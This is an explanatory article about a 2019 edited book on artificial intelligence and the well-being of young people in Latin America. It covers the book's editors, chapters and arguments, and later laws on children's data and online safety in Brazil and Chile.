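# The 2019 book on artificial intelligence and youth well-being in Latin America edited by Brossi, Dodds and Passeron

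## What is the book, and who made it?

*Inteligencia artificial y bienestar de las juventudes en América Latina* (2019) is a Spanish-language collection of essays on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the lives of young people in Latin America, edited by Lionel Brossi, Tomás Dodds and Ezequiel Passeron. The title means "Artificial intelligence and the well-being of youths in Latin America". LOM Ediciones, a publishing house in Santiago, Chile, published it in its sociology series. Researchers in Latin American youth studies usually use the plural *juventudes* ("youths") to stress that young people's conditions differ, for example between a wealthy district of Santiago and a village with no phone signal.

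The book has 276 pages. Yadira Palenzuela Fundora (2020), a psychologist in a youth research group at the University of Chile, reviewed it in *Reseña* ("Review"), published in the Chilean journal *Última Década*. Palenzuela Fundora counts 46 authors, including the three general editors and nine section editors. Passeron is both a general editor and a section editor. Palenzuela Fundora also gives a university web address where the book can be downloaded free. Digitalia Hispánica, an e-book service for libraries, carries it too.

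### The editors and their backers

Brossi trained as a journalist and earned a doctorate in literary theory and comparative literature in Barcelona before turning to young people and technology. According to the profile *Lionel Ricardo Brossi* from ANID, Chile's national research agency, Brossi has taught at the University of Chile since 2013, became director of international relations at its communication institute in 2018, and has been a faculty associate at Harvard since 2016.

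Passeron came from outside the university. A year before the book appeared, Passeron was director of Faro Digital, an Argentine organisation that works on young people's lives online, and sat on the steering committee of Conectados al Sur, a regional research network. *Jóvenes, transformación digital y formas de inclusión en América Latina* (Cobo, Cortesi, Brossi and colleagues, 2018) lists both posts; it was an earlier collection involving many of the same people. Dodds, the third editor, wrote with Brossi in the book's second part about technological infrastructures, which are the data centres, networks, platforms and software that digital services run on.

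Palenzuela Fundora lists six supporting bodies. The first is the network Conectados al Sur–Digitally Connected, through which many of the people involved came to work together. Digitally Connected, a partnership between UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, studies how children and young people around the world use digital media. Conectados al Sur is its branch for Latin America and the Caribbean. The Berkman Klein Center's *Digitally Connected & Conectados al Sur* describes the members as academics, practitioners, young people, activists, philanthropists, government officials and technology company staff who meet at events and do research together.

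Digitally Connected held its first regional symposium in Buenos Aires in December 2014, with UNICEF and Argentina's Ministry of Justice and Human Rights among the hosts. The University of Chile's communication institute co-hosted the second, in Santiago in May 2016, which dealt with marginalized young people: rural youth, LGBTQ youth, ethnic and racial minorities, young people with disabilities, and girls and young women. A third followed in Costa Rica in January 2018. By 2019 the network had spent about five years on unequal access, privacy, safety and digital skills. The book returns to these topics and adds AI.

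The second supporter, the communication institute (ICEI in Spanish), trains journalists and researches media, and was Brossi's department. The third, Faro Digital, was Passeron's organisation. Faro Digital (2025) reports that more than 1,400 students and teachers from 16 provinces took part in a hackathon it organised with Fundación Acindar, in which secondary school pupils designed responses to problems of employment, the environment and digital care. Passeron has continued to work on digital care, which *Cuidadanía digital como puentes de diálogo intergeneracionales* (Passeron Kitroser, Schroder and Stura, 2024) treats as a matter for conversation between generations. The first word of the title combines the Spanish words for "care" and "citizenship".

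Imhay is a Chilean centre that researches the mental health of adolescents and young people. ITS Rio is a Brazilian institute that works on technology, law and society. The Latin American chair in transmedia narratives is an academic programme on stories told across several media, often with audience contributions.

Some of these interests are clear from the table of contents. One whole part is on transmedia narratives, and Brazilians wrote all of the part on privacy, though Palenzuela Fundora does not report which body was responsible for which part. None of the five parts has mental health as its main subject, even though a mental health centre backed the book and its title includes "well-being".

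### Five parts, 23 chapters

The plan of the book, as Palenzuela Fundora reports it, is this:

| Part | Subject | Chapters | Countries | Contributors she names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AI is and is not | 3 | Chile, Brazil, Mexico | Sánchez (section editor) |
| 2 | AI and the inclusion or exclusion of youths | 5 | Colombia, Costa Rica, Argentina, Chile | Brossi, Dodds, Rocha, Guío, Bonilla, Crovo |
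| 3 | Young people, AI and education | 4 | Chile, Mexico, Brazil | Lombana and Passeron (section editors) |
| 4 | Well-being, safety and privacy | 5 | Brazil | – |
| 5 | Transmedia narratives | 6 | Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Spain | Bron, Castro |

Those are eleven of the 46 surnames. María José Ravalli and Sandra Cortesi wrote the foreword. The "Lombana" in the third part is Andrés Lombana-Bermúdez, a Colombian media researcher who also belongs to the Harvard network.

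Sources disagree on the page numbers of the education part. Lombana-Bermudez's online list of publications places it at pages 217 to 276, which would be the last sixty pages of the book. Palenzuela Fundora quotes its introduction from page 123 and the introduction to the transmedia part from page 223. Her numbers fit the order of the parts, so the range in the list probably belongs to the final part.

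The second and third parts cover who gains and who loses when algorithms are used in social life and schooling. The fourth ranges from disinformation to internet-connected toys that can collect data about children, and the fifth covers Netflix, Instagram and a voice assistant for the arts.

Of the book's 23 chapters, 22 come from six Latin American countries: Brazil (nine or ten), Chile (four), Argentina (three or four), Colombia and Mexico (two each), and Costa Rica (one). The closing chapter comes from Spain, although Palenzuela Fundora describes all 46 authors as Latin American. Both may be true if a Latin American author was working in Spain. No chapter comes from Peru, Bolivia, Ecuador, Venezuela, Paraguay or Uruguay, and Costa Rica is the only Central American country represented. Six countries is a respectable spread for an edited volume, but the selection is weighted towards the region's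 larger economies, so the findings may not apply to young people in countries such as Bolivia or Honduras.

### What the authors mean by AI

The first part, written for readers new to the subject, covers competing definitions of AI, the history of the technology, and the myths about it, which it traces mainly to books, films and the news media. It also introduces some applications aimed at young people and urges society to prepare for living with AI, including its risks.

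Sánchez, who edited this part, defines AI as intelligence that machines, rather than humans, show, and lists the tasks it covers: planning, understanding language, recognising objects and sounds, solving problems, and learning from experience. This definition depends on what a machine can do, regardless of how it works internally, so a chess program and a spam filter both count.

Sánchez then divides AI into narrow and general. Narrow AI does one kind of task very well, such as recognising faces, text or images. A face recognition system may match a photograph to a name faster than any person, but it cannot summarise a letter or plan a journey. General AI would have the full range of human intellectual abilities and could switch between such tasks as people do. The distinction matters for a book about young people because the two kinds raise different worries. Most films about AI depict general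 AI, as machines with minds and purposes of their own, but the AI that teenagers encountered on their phones in 2019 was narrow.

Palenzuela Fundora's review wrongly uses the robots of Boston Dynamics as an example of general AI. The American company's machines can walk, run and climb stairs, and its humanoid Atlas can do backflips. But engineers built the control software specifically for balance and movement, and in 2019 a person or a prepared routine still determined where the robot went and what it did. Atlas could not hold a conversation, learn chemistry or read a contract, so by Sánchez's own definition it was a set of narrow systems in a humanlike body.

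This mistake may be Sánchez's, or Palenzuela Fundora may have added it in the review. The example appears in brackets in the review's paraphrase, outside the quotation marks and without a page reference. If the mistake is Sánchez's, it is awkward for the book, because most people know these robots from online videos and the first part is meant to correct impressions of AI that people get from the media.

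The book came out about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when chatbots that write essays or offer companionship were not yet part of ordinary young people's lives. In most of the chapters that Palenzuela Fundora describes, "AI" means algorithms inside platforms. These are typically recommendation algorithms, which use past behaviour to predict what a user will want and choose what to show, as when Netflix suggests a series. The book also covers search engines, Instagram and a tutoring system at a Mexican university. The voice assistant for the arts, a project from Colombia, comes closest to a present-day chatbot.

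In a passage that Palenzuela Fundora quotes, the editors write that AI systems "select, evaluate, infer and take decisions" through processes so complex that people struggle to understand them or predict their effects. Those verbs suit systems that rank posts or sort applicants, but they don't cover systems that write, draw or talk. The distinction between narrow and general AI is also dated. A chatbot that translates, writes computer code and explains fractions does far more than the single task in Sánchez's description of narrow AI, but people still argue over whether it counts as general. When the authors warn about AI, they mostly have in mind what a platform shows young people and what it records about them. Each warning has to be assessed separately to see whether it also applies to systems that converse with users.

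### Was it the first of its kind?

Ravalli and Cortesi write in the foreword that the book is "the first collective initiative" to examine the intersection of young people's well-being and AI with a focus on Latin America and voices from the region. This claim is narrow, because only an earlier collective work on the same subject, with the same regional focus and with voices from the region, would disprove it.

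The obvious candidate is the 2018 collection, which Cobo and colleagues published in Montevideo with Penguin Random House. It is the larger project of the two. Nearly 400 people from 29 countries sent in proposals, and the eight editors chose 37 articles, a mixture of essays, research and accounts of practical work. They made social inclusion the central thread and organised the book around six themes:

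- identity and social life
- participation and organisation
- teaching and learning
- new occupations and the digital economy
- privacy and safety
- rights and responsibilities

AI is not among the six. An article in the volume might touch on algorithms, but that would not make the whole volume a book about AI, so this comparison does not contradict the foreword's claim.

Several people worked on both the 2018 and 2019 books, though. Brossi, Cortesi and Lombana-Bermúdez were among the eight editors of the 2018 book. Passeron was one of its academic collaborators and, with Brossi and Andrea Valdivia of the University of Chile, introduced its chapters on civic participation. Ravalli, a communication specialist at UNICEF Argentina, wrote the forewords to both books, and Digitally Connected and the University of Chile's communication institute supported both. Much of the later book's outlook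 already appears in the 2018 foreword, where Ravalli writes that digital inclusion means more than equipment and a connection, and that young people should also be able to take a full part in society and influence the matters that concern them. The second part of the 2019 book examines how AI affects inclusion and exclusion.

Lombana-Bermudez wrote or co-wrote two similar but shorter works. The first is a single-author article on the evolution of digital divides and the rise of AI, published in a Mexican journal of distance education in 2018. The second, "Youth and Artificial Intelligence: Where We Stand", has four authors, including Cortesi, and the Berkman Klein Center published it on 31 May 2019. It covers young people, AI and well-being, but it was produced at Harvard and its title doesn't mention a region.

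None of the three disproves the claim, and it is credible as a statement about books. But the people making it have a stake in the matter. Cortesi directed the Youth and Media project at the Berkman Klein Center, and Ravalli worked for UNICEF. The partnership between those two institutions is listed first among the book's supporters.

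## How does the book say AI affects young people's inclusion and education?

In the second part of the book, the contributors mostly worry that AI will deepen inequalities young people already live with, though they also say it contributes greatly to health and schooling. The third part is about what AI can do for learning. Palenzuela Fundora describes all the chapters in both parts except the Costa Rican one, but covers their arguments more fully than their methods, so the basis for a claim is often less clear than the claim itself.

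### Who owns the infrastructure

Brossi and Dodds write that a few private companies, mainly in the United States and China, control the technological infrastructure that young people's social lives depend on. They argue that this infrastructure and its users change together, and that leaving it out of discussions of users' political and cultural development is "a grave error". The passage probably comes from the introduction to the second part, since the chapters from Colombia, Costa Rica, Argentina and Chile seem to account for all of that part's five chapters. Palenzuela Fundora reports their view as an argument, without data.

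Mobile phone plans can influence what young people learn about the news. Many Latin American operators sell cheap plans on which WhatsApp does not use up the customer's data. A 17-year-old on one of these plans may receive a link in a family chat to a newspaper article about an election but have no data left to open it. The teenager then sees only the headline and relatives' comments.

The contributors also hold that AI can harm young people who have no access to it. Palenzuela Fundora does not explain how, but an education ministry might, for example, use software trained on records from schools with good internet connections to predict which pupils will drop out. Pupils in a village without a signal leave few records, so the software would predict badly for them and the extra support would go to others.

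*Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 countries for CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, and CENIA, Chile's national AI centre. The region has 8.8% of the world's people and 6.6% of its economic output, but only 1.12% of its investment in AI, about a sixth of what the size of its economy would suggest. (CEPAL's foreword, citing a different study, puts it at a quarter.) Brazil has more than 90% of the region's computing capacity, and over half of the 19 countries have no high-performance computing.

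These figures fit Brossi and Dodds's claim but do not prove it, because they compare countries and do not give the share that American or Chinese companies own. A data centre outside Santiago can belong to a company in Seattle, so ownership matters more as companies build in the region. Soto and colleagues count almost $200 million of public investment in data centres and more than $8 billion that private companies have announced for the next ten years. Google and Amazon Web Services also helped with the content of the index, which is a reason to look for ownership figures elsewhere.

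The claim is clearly true of the apps, since Meta owns Instagram and WhatsApp, Google owns YouTube, and TikTok comes from the Chinese company ByteDance. But software is more open than this suggests. Soto and colleagues describe Latam-GPT as the region's first large open language model, and find strong open-source programming in Honduras, El Salvador and Cuba, which have small economies. Local programmers can therefore write much of their own software, but most would have to run a large model on someone else's computers.

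### The child's interests as a legal test

Drawing on their work in Colombia, Rocha and Guío propose measures to make AI systems, and the institutions that design and run them, respect the rights of children, adolescents and youths. Their main proposal is that every AI policy, guideline and application should be legally as well as ethically required to respect the best interests of the child. Under this principle of children's rights law, a child's interests must be a primary consideration in decisions affecting the child. They also want legal procedures to protect young people's data. Palenzuela Fundora considers the proposal innovative for the region and the chapter especially important.

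Colombia already had children's rights laws to build on. The country's child welfare agency, ICBF, lists the 2006 Code of Childhood and Adolescence among the laws that put the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child into effect. The Convention's article on best interests names welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures, but not companies that make homework apps. Rocha and Guío's proposal would include them.

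The app might record how long pupils hesitate over each question, and the company might sell this information to advertisers. If best interests is only an ethical principle, the company can publish a statement supporting it and keep selling the information. Under a legal requirement, a regulator could ask how the company had weighed children's interests against its income, and order it to stop if the answer was poor. The company could still argue its case, because children's interests would be a primary consideration but not the only one. A regulator in Bogotá may also find it hard to enforce an order against a company with no office in Colombia.

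The proposal also leaves out some of the people the book is about. The Convention covers people under 18, while Colombian law defines people as young until 28. The principle of the best interests of the child would not apply to a 22-year-old whose job application an algorithm has rejected, who would need to rely on labour or discrimination law.

Rocha and Guío base their proposal on law and professional experience, which is a suitable approach but cannot show in advance whether the rule would work. Others have since taken up the same idea, including Trejo Medina (2024) in Mexico, whose *Inteligencia Artificial y Derechos Humanos* treats children's best interests as a guide for decisions about technology that gives them access to information but also exposes them to cyberbullying.

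### Instagram, video games and search

Two Chilean chapters look at platforms that many young people use. The first is about Instagram, whose interface puts the picture first and shows how many people liked it. Young users see which pictures collect likes, want likes themselves, and copy what works. The authors argue that this produces a style that tells viewers little about a person's place in society. A teenager who shares a bedroom with three siblings may post the same café photograph as one with a house by the sea. Lives and ways of presenting oneself that do not fit the style drop out of view.

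Only some of this is AI. A like button is ordinary design, but a recommendation algorithm uses AI to choose which pictures to show. The algorithm can speed up the copying by showing popular pictures to more people, who then like and imitate them. But recommendations can also encourage variety. A gay teenager in a small town may find ways of living and dressing on Instagram that nobody nearby has shown them.

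Palenzuela Fundora calls the chapter a case study but mentions no sample of users or posts, so it is safest to read the chapter as an interpretation of the interface. Part of that interpretation would be fairly easy to test. Instagram has let people hide like counts since 2021, and researchers could compare what the same teenagers post before and after hiding them.

In the second Chilean case, the authors ask how the programming and stories of video games could subvert the practices that exclude young Latin Americans. The story determines who the characters are, and the programming determines what a player can do with them. For example, a game set on a poor housing estate could have the residents' choices move the plot, instead of using the estate as scenery for a shoot-out. Finding out whether games actually subvert exclusion would require studying players before and after they play, and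 Palenzuela Fundora reports no such study.

Bonilla and Crovo, from Argentina, write about how young people look for information online. Some do not know that algorithms select and order what they see, and cannot critically judge what they find. Bonilla and Crovo argue that these young people miss a great many opportunities, and that the digital world reproduces offline inequalities, partly through algorithms.

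For example, two pupils might search online for a university scholarship. One assumes that the first page of results shows every scholarship available, clicks the top link, which is an advertisement for a private loan, and gives up. The other knows that a company has ranked the results and sold some of the places on the page, so this pupil adds the education ministry's name to the search and finds a scholarship.

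Palenzuela Fundora reports no survey or experiment to support this argument, though it is persuasive, and the cause is hard to isolate. Pupils who know about ranking probably also have better connections, better schools and parents who have filled in such forms before. If those advantages mostly explain why these pupils find the grant, a lesson on algorithms will help less than Bonilla and Crovo suggest. A fair test would be to teach the lesson in some schools and not in others, then compare how many pupils find the grant. The question is more pressing now that search engines put an AI-written answer above the links, because a pupil can stop reading before reaching any source.

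### The four chapters on education

In their introduction to the third part, Lombana and Passeron write that educators have used AI in teaching since the 1990s, with good results. The history goes back at least to 1970, when Jaime Carbonell described SCHOLAR, a program that questioned students about the geography of South America. Lombana and Passeron list the promises of AI in education, among them the "democratisation of knowledge", inclusion and better learning at school, university and home, but accept that much remains to be done in the region.

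The Chilean chapter recommends teaching computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into steps that a computer could carry out, as an effective way to reduce inequality. Palenzuela Fundora reports no trial showing that it is effective. Inequality will grow if private schools in the capital teach computational thinking well and rural schools barely teach it.

One of the two Brazilian chapters has firmer evidence. It uses Kids Online Brasil, a national survey linked to an international network that compares children's rights, skills, opportunities and risks online, and finds that social inequalities show up in children's digital skills. Palenzuela Fundora doesn't describe the sample or say how large the gap is. The direction of the finding is believable, but the appropriate policy would depend on the size of the gap.

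*Uso da Internet por crianças e adolescentes no Brasil*, an article based mainly on the 2019 surveys, gives the survey definition of an internet user as anyone who went online at least once in the previous three months. A child who borrowed a neighbour's phone once in that period counts the same as a child with a laptop and a fast connection. Two social groups could therefore have nearly equal shares of users but very unequal skills, which helps explain why skills need to be measured separately. A survey can show that poorer children have fewer skills, but it can't by itself show whether the cause is the device, the school, the family or something else.

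The second Brazilian chapter presents online reading as valuable because readers can share texts, work on them together and discuss them. A teenager who posts a story chapter by chapter and rewrites the ending after readers complain is doing all three. As far as Palenzuela Fundora describes it, this chapter also consists of argument, and AI seems to play a small part in it.

### How a tutoring system chooses an exercise

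The Mexican chapter describes an intelligent tutoring system in use in B@UNAM, the online upper secondary programme of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). This teaching software estimates what a student knows and adapts the next exercise or explanation. UNAM first developed the programme for Mexican migrants in the United States and later opened it to students in Mexico. Students take one subject at a time, with an online teacher for the subject and a separate human tutor who specialises in educational psychology.

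The software is probably ADA, short for *Asistente de Aprendizaje* ("learning assistant"). UNAM's *Reporte de Producción Académica* (2024) lists a project from January 2018 to December 2019 to bring an intelligent tutoring system of that name into B@UNAM courses. Palenzuela Fundora does not name the system, but the dates and the programme match. If it is ADA, the book came out before or just as the project ended.

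Many tutoring systems continually update their estimate of the probability that a student has mastered a skill. The example below uses invented numbers to show one common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing. UNAM's system may work differently.

A student is learning to add fractions with different denominators. The software starts with a 40% probability that the student has the skill. It assumes that a student who has the skill answers correctly 90% of the time, and that a student who lacks it guesses correctly 20% of the time. The student gets the first exercise right. The new probability is the share of all correct answers that would come from students with the skill:

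(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75

The software also assumes a 20% chance that a student who lacked the skill learned it by doing the exercise, which raises the estimate from 75% to 80%. It moves on if the estimate is above 95%, goes back to an explanation if it is below 50%, and sets another exercise if it is in between, as it is here.

This time the student gets it wrong. Students with the skill slip 10% of the time, and students without it fail 80% of the time:

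(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 ÷ 0.24 = 0.33

After the same allowance for learning, the estimate is 47%. The software shows an explanation of common denominators and then an easier sum. If the second answer had been right, the estimate would have reached 96% and the student would have moved on to the next topic.

All of this is narrow AI, and it can be useful, but its results depend heavily on its assumptions. If the software underestimates the chance of a lucky guess, it will move students on before they understand the material. It also cannot distinguish a student who misunderstands fractions from one whose little brother has taken over the keyboard.

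According to Palenzuela Fundora, the Mexican chapter demonstrates that students can get personalised learning and that software can automate some teaching tasks. This shows that the system runs, but finding out whether students learn more with it would require a comparison with similar students who had only the teacher and the human tutor. Researchers elsewhere in Mexico were already evaluating such systems. In *Diseño y evaluación de un sistema tutor inteligente*, Gaytán Ramírez, Rico Páez and colleagues (2020) built one to evaluate with upper secondary students at the National Polytechnic Institute. Their software uses a different statistical method, naive Bayes, which sorts students into categories by combining several pieces of evidence as if each were independent of the others.

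### AI in the region's schools since the book

*Uso de RAG en el desarrollo de guiones instruccionales de B@UNAM* (Sarmiento and Terrazas, 2025) describes a later use of AI at B@UNAM, a system that helps staff write course scripts. It searches a collection that includes more than 1,450 learning goals UNAM considers indispensable at this level, then gives the relevant ones to a language model, which drafts text from them. The tutoring system adapted exercises to one student at a time, but a mistake in a course script could reach everyone who takes the course, which makes the staff's checks of the drafts important.

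Adaptive teaching has also continued. In *Nivelación inteligente* (2026), Aldape-Valdes, Rincon-Flores and colleagues studied AI-based catch-up teaching at Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private Mexican university. They turned to it because ordinary remedial courses in science and mathematics had produced disappointing results and the gaps in students' preparation had widened after the pandemic closures. The students were already at university, however, so the study is weak evidence about the inclusion that Lombana and Passeron had in mind.

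Discussion of AI in the region's schools has shifted from whether it will arrive to what it does there. In 2023, OEI, an intergovernmental organisation, and ProFuturo, an education foundation, studied the future of AI in Latin American education. Two years later they mapped projects that already existed, with separate chapters on the risks and the challenges (OEI and ProFuturo, 2025). CLADE (2026), a network that campaigns for the right to education, started a course on the critical use of AI because students, teachers and school administrators were already using it. Both documents are good evidence that AI is now present in education, but a map of projects and a training course cannot show that pupils learn more or that the poorest pupils are catching up.

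Access to AI tools has spread faster than the book's contributors could have known in 2019. Soto and colleagues estimate that the region accounts for 15% to 20% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps, roughly double its share of the population. Peru, Uruguay, Panama and the Dominican Republic, none of which has a chapter in the book, are among the countries that stand out for using these apps. This supports one of the old promises, since a pupil with a phone can now get an explanation of fractions at any hour without a special platform or a place at UNAM.

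Teaching has not kept up. Soto and colleagues find that 13 of the 19 countries have school curricula that do not develop early AI skills, and 11 have no university that offers a doctorate in AI. The region's scores are about four times as high for basic AI literacy as for specialised talent. Soto and colleagues warn that without more specialists, the region may become a consumer of AI with little influence over how the technology develops. Brossi and Dodds had a similar fear about infrastructure.

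## What does the book say about privacy, safety and the media young people use?

A teenager who installs a foreign company's app also accepts the company's data rules, usually by tapping a button under a text that few people read. The fourth part of the book covers what this means for privacy and safety, and the fifth covers stories and entertainment on the same platforms. Palenzuela Fundora doesn't name the fourth part's authors or say which of its five chapters covers which subject, so the chapters' shared argument is clearer than their individual ones.

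### Who should be responsible for privacy

One argument in the book is that companies write their privacy and safety policies for adults, so the policies do not openly recognise the risks to young people. Young users are still expected to know the policy of every system they use, and the makers' social responsibility is left out of the discussion. Palenzuela Fundora adds that adults also know little about these policies, and that some Latin American countries had no law protecting privacy.

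It is unreasonable to expect teenagers to read every privacy policy, as an example with invented but realistic numbers illustrates. A 15-year-old with 20 apps, each with a 4,000-word policy, would have to read 80,000 words. At 200 words a minute, that would take six hours and forty minutes, and there would be more to read whenever a company revised its policy. Simpler language would shorten the task, but a teenager who understood every line still could not negotiate. They would have to accept the terms or do without the app their class uses to arrange homework.

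The makers know what their systems record and can change the settings for everyone at once, which is a good reason to give them more of the duty to protect children. But a company with that duty has to find out which of its users are children, and may ask everyone for proof of age. It may also find it cheaper to shut teenagers out than to make the service safe for them.

### What happens to the data from a connected toy

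One subject of the fourth part is the benefits and challenges of connected toys with parental controls. These toys belong to the "internet of things", the everyday objects that send and receive data online. Leal (2017), in a Brazilian civil law journal, notes that people sometimes use "artificial intelligence" as another name for the internet of things. The two are different, since a teddy bear that only passes on a recorded message from a grandmother needs no AI, though it can still leak the message.

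The table below uses an imaginary talking doll as an example because Palenzuela Fundora does not describe a particular toy. Real products differ in what they record and how long they keep it.

| Stage | What happens | What a parental control can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The microphone picks up the child's question and any other voices in the room. The doll's phone app already has the child's name and birthday. | Switch the microphone off or limit the hours of use |
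| Sending | The doll passes the recording to a phone or router, which sends it to the company's server, perhaps abroad. | Very little while the doll is in use |
| Answering | Software, sometimes from another company, turns the speech into text and chooses a reply. | Block certain topics |
| Storing | The company keeps the recording, the text or both. | Delete the copies that the app shows |
| Reusing | Staff or business partners may use the data to improve the product or, where the law allows, to sell advertising. | Refuse uses that the company makes optional |

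Much of the risk lies with the company, where parents' controls have no effect. In 2017 security researchers found that the maker of CloudPets, a range of internet-connected soft toys, had left its customer database unprotected. The database contained the details of more than 800,000 accounts and references to about two million voice messages between children and their families. Even a parent who had set a strong password could not have prevented this. That year Germany's telecommunications regulator banned the doll My Friend Cayla because a stranger nearby could connect to it by Bluetooth and listen or speak to the child.

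A parent's consent also can't cover everybody in the room. A visiting friend may tell the doll a secret, and the friend's parents have never seen the policy. The controls also give parents access to things a child may want to keep from them. A five-year-old may not mind a father listening to the recordings, but a twelve-year-old probably would.

Brazilian lawyers have kept writing about these toys. *O tratamento de dados das crianças e adolescentes* (2020) examines them under Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, which requires specific and prominent consent from at least one parent or guardian. Ramalho, Melo and Costa (2025) discuss the toys' privacy and security risks in *Internet das Coisas (IoT) e os direitos das crianças*. Consent is a weak defence because it depends on a parent reading the kind of policy that adults know little about, as Palenzuela Fundora remarks.

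### Democracy, information bubbles and automated government

The fourth part also covers AI's effect on democracy, the bubbles of information and disinformation around young people, and the critical judgement they need when searching online. In an information bubble, a person sees mostly material that agrees with what they already think. A recommendation algorithm could produce one by showing people more of whatever they click on. For example, a 16-year-old who watches two videos claiming an election was stolen might be shown a third and stop seeing the electoral court's reply.

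Palenzuela Fundora reports no measurements of such bubbles, and later research gives reason for caution about how much to blame the algorithm. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some American adults on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months around the 2020 election. They found no significant effect on political polarisation. The experiment was short and did not include Latin American teenagers. Still, much of the disinformation in Brazil's 2018 election spread through WhatsApp groups, where messages appear in the order people send them. Bubbles can form there because people choose their groups and trust their relatives.

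Palenzuela Fundora mentions another subject, "models of governance based on autonomous systems", without explaining it. An example could be a city that uses software to allocate secondary school places. The software may be quicker than a clerk and less prone to favouritism, but a pupil who loses a place needs to know why and whom to ask for a correction. Brazil's general data protection law lets people request a review of a decision made by software alone. By 2019 the law no longer required a human to carry out the review, so a second program could do it.

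### Five chapters from one country

Palenzuela Fundora objects that Brazilians wrote all five chapters in this part. She thinks this unbalances a book that had until then tried to present different realities, though she concedes that it shows how advanced the Brazilian discussion was. It also makes her wonder how far the other countries still have to go in protecting young people.

The objection is fair. Brazil has its own language and a very large market, and it had already passed a data protection law when the book appeared. A regulator in a small country has much less power over a company like Google, so a remedy that works in Brazil may fail in Honduras.

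Later events support her concession. Alana (2026), a Brazilian children's rights organisation, describes Brazil's new law on children's online safety as pioneering in Latin America.

### What the law now requires in Brazil

Brazil enacted the Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, or ECA Digital, on 17 September 2025, and it took effect on 17 March 2026. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that it is the first Brazilian law to set specific rules and penalties for digital platforms in child protection, and that it shifts part of the responsibility for children's safety to technology companies. The law is close to what the book's fourth part called for.

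The official text, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), applies to digital products and services that are aimed at people under 18 or that they are likely to use, wherever the company is. The child's best interests are the standard, as in Rocha and Guío's proposal, and the law's definition of those interests includes privacy, mental health, access to information and well-being. Among other duties, companies must:

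- start every child's account on the most protective privacy settings
- avoid designs that encourage compulsive use
- give parents tools to limit time, see which adults a child is in contact with, and switch off personalised recommendations
- link the accounts of users up to the age of 16 to a parent's or guardian's account

The law also bans profiling children to target commercial advertising at them, and it bans loot boxes, which are paid random rewards in video games. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its group's revenue in Brazil, and a court can suspend or prohibit its activities.

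The default settings matter most for the book's argument, because they protect a child whose parents never open the policy. The law also solves part of the problem of age checks by barring companies from using the data they collect for checking age for any other purpose. App stores and operating systems must be able to send other services an "age signal", which can confirm that a user is, say, under 16 without giving a name.

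Alana says the law covers connected toys and AI chatbots, among other products. Products that let parents monitor children must keep images and sounds secure, and must tell the child about the monitoring in suitable language. This partly addresses the twelve-year-old's position, though knowing that a parent is listening doesn't give a child privacy.

*Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (Imprensa Nacional, 2026) adds detailed rules that were not an obvious need in 2019, when the book was published. It lists four features that encourage excessive use: hiding natural stopping points, starting new content the user didn't request, rewarding time spent, and sending too many notifications. If children are likely to use a company's conversational AI, the company must make clear that it is automated, prevent it from manipulating children's behaviour, assess its risks to their health and safety,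 and build in safeguards.

Enforcement has been slower. ANPD, the national data protection agency, began by monitoring app stores and operating systems, and asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for documents by July 2026. ANPD's *Eca Digital (English)* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start of planned enforcement actions, although the agency can act earlier on serious complaints. It is too soon to know whether children are safer, but people outside the companies should be able to find out, because the law requires large platforms to publish reports twice a year and all internet applications to give researchers free access to relevant data.

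### What the law now requires in Chile

Chile, where the book was published, has taken a narrower approach. Its 1999 privacy law had no special rules for children. A new data protection law, number 21.719, was published in the official gazette in December 2024, with an effective date of 1 December 2026. Under the new law, organisations may use data about people under 18 only in the young person's best interests and with respect for their growing autonomy. For children under 14, organisations generally need a parent's or guardian's consent. From 14, the adult rules on consent apply, except that sensitive data, such as health records, still requires a parent's consent until 16.

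This law covers data, so it has no equivalent to Brazil's rules on loot boxes or compulsive design. It also leaves a good deal to consent. A 14-year-old in Valparaíso can still accept an app's terms alone, which the book criticized, but the company must now be able to show that its use of the data serves the teenager's interests. In both countries the special protection ends at 18, after which young people again have to rely on reading the privacy policy.

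### How Netflix chooses what to recommend

The fifth part is more hopeful. Its six chapters are about transmedia narratives, stories told across several media, and Palenzuela Fundora describes three of them in some detail. Like the fourth part, they start from the premise that machines learn from the data people hand over when they accept terms and conditions, but they focus mainly on what that data makes possible.

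Bron, from Argentina, explains that Netflix recommends titles by comparing the features of films and series in its catalogue with those of titles a user has watched and rated well. The example below uses invented titles and scores to show the principle. Netflix's real system is far more elaborate.

Camila has liked two series and disliked a third. Each feature of a series she liked gains a point, and each feature of the series she disliked loses a point.

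| Series | Features | Camila's rating |
|---|---|---|
| *Recreo* | Spanish, school, crime | Liked |
| *Último banco* | Spanish, school, romance | Liked |
| *Precinct* | crime, police | Disliked |

Camila's totals are 2 for Spanish, 2 for school, 1 for romance, 0 for crime and −1 for police. A new school comedy in Spanish scores 2 + 2 = 4. Comedy adds nothing because she has not rated one. A police drama in Spanish scores 2 − 1 = 1. Netflix would put the school comedy at the top of her screen.

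Bron argues that the calculation is not enough. Netflix also uses observation and offline experiments, and Bron stresses that social research improves the results. The company might, for example, show two groups of 100 teenagers different cover pictures for the comedy. If 30 in the first group choose the series and 45 in the second, the second picture is probably better, but the counts don't show why. Interviews might reveal that the first picture made the series look like something for younger children. They might also reveal that half the group share an account with their parents, in which case the ratings describe a family rather than a teenager.

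Other research supports the general picture. *Impacte dels serveis over-the-top en la generació de comunitats de gustos* (2020) describes how subscription services group viewers by taste across national borders, and suggests that this partly explains why the services are investing more in original programmes. Iglesias Albores (2022) monitored the viewing of twelve Netflix users in different countries to study how the company uses their information to predict what they will watch. The study can illustrate how recommendations work, but its sample is too small to show how they affect young viewers in general.

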